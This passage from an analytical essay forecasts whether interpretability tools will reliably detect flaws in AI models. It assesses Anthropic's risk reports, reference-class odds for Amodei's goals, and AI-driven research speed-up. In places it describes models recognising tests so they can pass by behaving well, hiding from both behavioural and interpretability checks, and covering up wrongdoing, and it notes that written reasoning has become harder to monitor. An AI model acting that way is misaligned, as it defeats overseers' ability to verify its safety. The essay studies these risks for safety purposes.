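The main reply is one that Nanda makes himself. A safeguard doesn't have to be reliable to be useful, as long as it sometimes catches what the others miss. Suppose that an interpretability scan and a test of behaviour each catch half of dangerous models and clear 95% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, two clean results reduce a 10% risk to

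$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5^2}{0.1 \times 0.5^2 + 0.9 \times 0.95^2} \approx 0.03$$

or 3%, compared with 5.5% after either check alone. If both checks miss exactly the same dangerous models, the second one adds almost nothing. So a mediocre tool that fails for different reasons can be worth more than a better one that repeats the errors of existing tests.

Behavioural tests and interpretability may make different errors. A model that recognises a behavioural test can pass it by behaving well, but the recognition may still be visible in its activations, and NLAs seem to have found it there. Researchers can also use interpretability to improve the behavioural test, by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and checking whether it still behaves well. But if an AI were clever enough to hide from both kinds of check, their errors would no longer be independent, and Nanda was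 most pessimistic about this case.

The usefulness of interpretability also depends on how good the other checks are. In 2025 Nanda thought reading a model's written reasoning was probably an easier way to make early powerful systems safer. That method has since become less dependable. For example, Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So interpretability could add more now than it did in 2025, even if the tools had not improved.

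### How much Anthropic's safety case relies on interpretability

Without a tool that can verify safety, Anthropic relies on many kinds of evidence to argue in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It rated this risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, as a blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

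The argument has eight main claims. One is that models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and another is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of flaw. The claim closest to verifying safety is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which means roughly that the models don't have seriously bad aims that affect most of what they do and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four arguments for it:

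- Its experience with earlier models suggests that such aims are unlikely.
- Its experiments with training designed to produce bad models suggest that they are somewhat unlikely.
- The way it trained these particular models makes them somewhat unlikely.
- Its assessment of the models' alignment makes them unlikely.

Interpretability doesn't appear in any of the headings in this part of the report. It fits most naturally in the alignment assessment, which is about six pages long and also has to cover tests of behaviour. Judging by this outline, interpretability probably supports part of one of the four arguments for one of the eight claims. Anthropic's earlier *Risk Report* (February 2026) had a section called "Exploratory interpretability investigations", but it was only about a page long. If a safety case depended heavily on interpretability, the section on it would presumably be longer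 and wouldn't be labelled exploratory.

However, the outline could understate its importance. Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview devotes more than 25 pages to topics such as what happens inside the model when it takes destructive actions or covers up wrongdoing, and whether it recognises tests without saying so. That last question affects much of the other evidence, because good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model recognised the test. The August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If Anthropic's tools underestimate awareness, as the NLA did in the blackmail test, the behavioural evidence is weaker than it looks.

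Anthropic asked a Claude model to review the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model found the report largely faithful but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Some evaluations had leaked into the training data, which could make it easier for models to recognise them. The reviewer noted its own obvious conflict of interest, but this criticism went against Anthropic's interest.

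Like Anthropic, OpenAI relies mostly on evidence other than interpretability. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that deliberately try to expose bad behaviour. Interpretability could help with the monitoring and the audits, but OpenAI does not list it as a separate approach.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check how well the tools work on the models that matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could question its reasoning but couldn't run a scan themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing.

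## Assessing the 2027 goal and the five-to-ten-year bet

Anthropic's goal for 2027 and Amodei's bet on a reliable diagnostic between April 2030 and April 2035 are both unresolved. The odds method gives a rough probability for each, but several of the inputs are guesses, so the results below are only illustrations, and readers can substitute their own inputs.

### Two claims and two levels

To assess either claim, we first need an event that somebody could check. One candidate is a tool finding, with few false alarms, more than half of the natural flaws that people eventually discover in a leading new model. To meet the goal, this has to happen by the end of 2027, or within four weeks on the stricter reading of the deadline. The chance of it happening within four weeks is close to zero.

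A fair reading of the bet is the same event with a deadline of April 2035. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. A high probability presumably means well over half, so the actual bet may be harder to win than this version.

Showing that a dangerous tendency is absent is harder still, and neither claim covers it. This task needs a separate calculation because a regulator who hears that a tool is reliable may assume that any model the tool clears is safe.

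### Four reference classes

The cases in earlier sections give a low and a high base rate for each of four classes.

| Reference class | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dated technical targets | 7%: hydrogen capacity that opened in 2023, as a share of what developers had announced in 2021 | 30%: honours theses that students submitted by the date they predicted |
| Promised practical uses | 5%: promising laboratory findings that became licensed treatments | 42%: Collins's forecasts for 2010 and 2020 that were met or mostly met |
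| Trend-driven technologies | 50%: how often reality should beat a well-made middle forecast | 83%: energy technologies that became cheaper than the trend models' middle forecast (five of six) |
| AI capability milestones | 20%: famous AI forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger graded as hits (one of five) | 80%: benchmarks on which AI reached the median forecast in Epoch AI's survey (four of five) |

The 2027 goal most resembles other technical targets with set dates, because Anthropic named a date for something it did not yet know how to do.

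The bet looks more like a promised practical use, because it starts from promising research and ends with a working diagnostic. But these rates may be too low for the bet, because a new drug has to wait years for trials in people, while researchers can often test an idea about a model in days.

Researchers lack the trend data that would make trend-driven technologies a good comparison. They can count the features they have found, but nobody has measured, year by year, what share of natural flaws the tools detect. Enthusiasts will probably prefer to compare the forecast with AI milestones. That comparison suits forecasts about planted flaws, where a computer can check the answer, but it is a poor match for natural flaws and a worse one for showing that flaws are absent.

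### What the classes imply

Nearly all these cases began with a hopeful forecast, so raising the odds because Amodei is optimistic would count optimism twice. Evidence that has appeared since April 2025 can still change the odds.

The most important evidence about the 2027 goal is how weak the tools are with 13 months left. Without access to the training data, the best published success rate on the planted-motive test was 12% to 15%, and nobody has a reliable figure for natural flaws. Suppose tools look this weak a year before the deadline in 20% of the cases where a team meets such a goal and 80% of the cases where it misses. The likelihood ratio is then 0.25, which lowers a base rate of 30% to 10%. The 0.25 is a guess. A ratio of 0.5 would give 18%, and 0.1 would give 4%.

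Weak tools in 2026 are much poorer evidence about 2035 than about 2027, so the calculation leaves the base rates for the five-to-ten-year bet unchanged. The changes of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic might justify lowering them a little.

A tool that could show flaws are absent would also find most flaws, so it can't be more likely than a tool that finds most flaws. The laboratory findings offer a loose guide to how much less likely it should be. Of the 101 findings, 19 had a favourable trial, and five of those 19, or about 26%, led to a licensed treatment. The table multiplies the chance of a tool that finds most flaws by that share.

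| Reference class | Bet: finds most natural flaws | Bet: shows absence | Goal: finds most natural flaws | Goal: shows absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated technical targets | 7% to 30% | 2% to 8% | 2% to 10% | Under 1% to 3% |
| Promised practical uses | 5% to 42% | 1% to 11% | 1% to 15% | Under 1% to 4% |
| Trend-driven technologies | 50% to 83% | 13% to 22% | 20% to 55% | 5% to 14% |
| AI capability milestones | 20% to 80% | 5% to 21% | 6% to 50% | 2% to 13% |

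The chance of winning the bet ranges from 5% to 83%, depending almost entirely on the reference class. Someone who can't choose a class can take a weighted average of the midpoints. Weights of 30% each for dated targets, practical uses and AI milestones, and 10% for trends, give the bet a 34% chance and the goal a 16% chance. Doubling the weight on AI milestones, taking the extra from dated targets and practical uses, raises the bet's chance to 43%. Both estimates for the bet are well below the 70% or more that "bet strongly" suggests.

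The chance of showing that flaws are absent is 22% or less in every class, but this assumes that 26% of the tools that find most flaws could also show absence. If half could, the highest chance would be just over 40%.

### If AI speeds up the research

Most of these base rates come from research that people did without much help from AI. If AI now does a large part of the work, the old rates may be too low, and this is the best reason to distrust the calculation.

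The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. It also reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

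Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how strongly that evidence supports a doubling.

Sceptics have reason not to dismiss the estimate, because some careful observers had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams,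 including those working on AI, as soon as early 2027.

If all the remaining work on the diagnostic went twice as fast from December 2026, the 40 months left until April 2030 would shrink to 20, and the 100 left until April 2035 would shrink to 50. The window would then run from August 2028 to early 2031. The 13 months left before the end of 2027 would cover 26 months of work at the old pace.

This assumes that every part of the work speeds up. If only a share $s$ goes $a$ times as fast, a job that would have taken $T$ months takes

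$$T\left(1 - s + \frac{s}{a}\right)$$

| Assumption | Early end of the window | Late end |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | April 2030 | April 2035 |
| All the work goes 1.4 times as fast | April 2029 | November 2032 |
| All the work goes twice as fast | August 2028 | February 2031 |
| Half the work goes twice as fast | June 2029 | March 2033 |
| Half the work goes ten times as fast | October 2028 | July 2031 |

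Speeding up half of the work tenfold helps slightly less than doubling the pace of all of it. Even if AI did that half instantly, the other half would still take 20 months at the early end. In the discussion of Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's coding, a reader similarly argued that faster coding can at most double researchers' output if they used to spend half their time on other work and each piece of code still needs as much of that work.

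### Work that stays slow

Some of the work on a diagnostic probably can't go much faster. To learn what share of natural flaws a tool finds, researchers must wait for people to discover flaws in other ways, and some flaws may appear only after months of use. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the doubling applies to more complex work.

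Experiments need computing power as well as people. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

$$\text{pace of research} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

With the same computing power, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the pace. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic's researchers may need to be about ten times as fast to explain a doubling in the models' progress. This is partly because progress also depends on the computing power used for training, and partly because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

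Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to that figure. But METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers had shown.

If Cotra's model also holds for interpretability, researchers who worked ten times as fast with the same computing power would make progress about 3.2 times as fast at first, then more slowly as the easy discoveries ran out. A company could speed up progress by giving them more computing power, but the teams building stronger models want it too.

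Working faster also can't help an approach that would never have succeeded. If 40% of such efforts ever succeed, speed alone can't raise the chance above 40%. The laboratory findings that hadn't reached human studies early on rarely did so later, which suggests that many were failures and not just late.

Optimists can reply that AI lets researchers try more approaches, which would raise the 40% itself. AI's results in mathematics make this plausible. A listener who thinks the speed-up doubles the odds of winning the bet should raise their estimate from 34% to 51%. But anyone who has given the AI milestones a lot of weight has already counted part of the speed-up.

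### Models that change in the meantime

Interpretability researchers have to keep up with new models, unlike geneticists, who had a fixed genome to read. Suppose they work twice as fast as before, but each month's changes to the models add half a month of work at the old pace. They then make net progress at 1.5 times the old pace, which puts the window at early 2029 to mid-2032. If each month's changes add a full month of work, their net progress is no faster than the old pace.

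Lindsey describes a shift towards models that solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. That shift also leaves researchers with less text to compare with the tools' findings.

Anthropic warned in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished before the model's release. A tool could therefore find most flaws in last year's model and still be too slow to use on one that is about to be released.

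A discovery that makes models easier to read would shrink the remaining work instead of adding to it. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire reported one in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), arguing that researchers can describe and predict what individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, respond to. If they are right, the field may be able to skip much of the untangling it had expected to do.

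### Questions for a new claim

Goodfire's result will not be the last encouraging announcement. Five questions help a listener decide how much one of them should change a forecast:

- Does the claim concern explaining a known behaviour, finding planted flaws, finding most natural flaws, or showing that a tendency is absent?
- What date does the speaker give, and is it a goal or a forecast?
- Who will judge whether it came true, and what will they have access to?
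- What did the same people forecast before, and what happened?
- What does the speaker gain if others believe it?

Goodfire's claim is about explaining what parts of a model do. Such explanations could help find flaws, but the researchers would still have to test whether they do. The claim includes no date for a safety tool, so it can't directly confirm or refute either of Amodei's.

Outsiders can check some of Goodfire's work because it studied models that anyone can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the critic testingthewaters (2026) found the work well thought through but regretted that nobody knows whether it applies to the leading companies' unpublished designs. A regulator would most want to check those companies' models.

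A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. His recent audit of another model found one main function, or two related ones, for about 97% of neurons. These figures don't establish a trend, because the audits used different models and standards, but they do suggest that insiders' earlier expectations about neurons were too pessimistic. This is a reason to widen a forecast in both directions.

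Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to wait for others to repeat the work, but not to assume it is wrong. The result should probably slightly raise the estimated chance that the five-to-ten-year bet succeeds, and hardly change the estimate for the 2027 goal.

### Getting better forecasts

Much of the uncertainty in these estimates comes from claims that nobody can score. Companies could fix that fairly cheaply.

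They could start by agreeing on a test before anyone runs it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the Google DeepMind team's change of direction, recommends judging interpretability work on tasks with measurable results, and the team already does this. Anthropic's 2026 goal for red-teaming named a standard to match or beat, so the company could later report a score. But its interpretability goal was to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", without specifying how much signal would be enough.

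A clear test for the 2027 goal might use 40 models, half of them with a serious flaw. To make the test more realistic, the organisers could include flaws that arose by accident in earlier training runs. If a tool found 15 of the 20 flawed models, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 51% to 91%. The lower end is just above half, which is just enough to support the word "most". The organisers would need new models for each test, because developers could tune a tool to pass a test they had already seen.

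People outside the company should run the test without telling the auditors which models are flawed. Otherwise, an auditor who knows that every model has a flaw can keep looking until they find one, and nobody learns how often the tool raises false alarms. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that companies can give outsiders the necessary access, and show why that access matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement with the auditors should guarantee their right to publish the score, even if the company redacts how its tool works.

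Companies should also attach probabilities to their goals. Anthropic gives its confidence in words. It was "highly confident" that it would finish an internal report and choose its first security projects, and it did both. It had "moderate confidence" in the red-teaming goal, which it met early, and in the interpretability part of a goal that it later retired. These words may well reflect how hard the goals were, but nobody can check their calibration, since one success and one retirement would fit a 40% probability as well as a 60% one.

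Amodei could replace "bet strongly" with a probability for each of several dates, such as the end of 2027, April 2030 and April 2035, and update those probabilities every six months. If he also forecast the result of each new audit, readers could judge his forecasting record long before 2035.

Forecasts from neighbouring fields would help correct any optimism that interpretability researchers share. Good candidates include people who test models' behaviour, computer security researchers, and neuroscientists who have tried to explain brains from recordings of neurons. They should see the same evidence as the insiders and forecast the same event. Outsiders can be too pessimistic, as many were about AI's progress in mathematics, so it makes sense to publish both groups' forecasts and learn over time which deserves more weight.

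### When one error costs more than the other

Better forecasts will take years to accumulate, and some decisions about AI have to be made before then. Anyone deciding now needs to compare the harm of giving current forecasts too much weight with the harm of giving them too little.

Consider a government deciding whether to pay for a backup in case interpretability isn't ready, such as stronger limits on what models can do without human approval. If the backup costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ when the tools fail, it is worth paying for when

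$$p < 1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the tools work in time. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the government should pay unless $p$ is above 95%. If the backup would prevent only half of that loss, the threshold drops to 90%. The most favourable class gives the bet 83%, so the government should pay in either case and doesn't need to settle which class is right.

A funder who thinks the bet will probably fail can still justify spending more on interpretability. A grant that raises the chance of a working tool from 30% to 32% is worth making if success is worth more than 50 times the grant. Partial progress also has value, since Amodei is probably right that each advance makes some problems easier to find.

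The most demanding decision is whether to release a model because a scan found nothing. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one, a company should release only when the chance of danger is below about 1%. In the earlier example, where 10% of models were dangerous, a scan that caught 90% of them still left a risk of 1.2%, which is slightly too high. Someone who thinks delay does much more harm than this ratio assumes, for example because it holds up new medicines, will accept a higher risk. A better forecast won't resolve that disagreement, because it is about how much harm delay does.

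Governments and companies can avoid some of these problems by tying a decision to a test result instead of a date. A law that requires every new model to pass an interpretability scan from 2028 would give false reassurance if the scans don't work by then. A law could instead start by requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability, as Amodei proposes, and make scans compulsory only once a tool has passed a blind audit, which could happen before 2028 or not at all.
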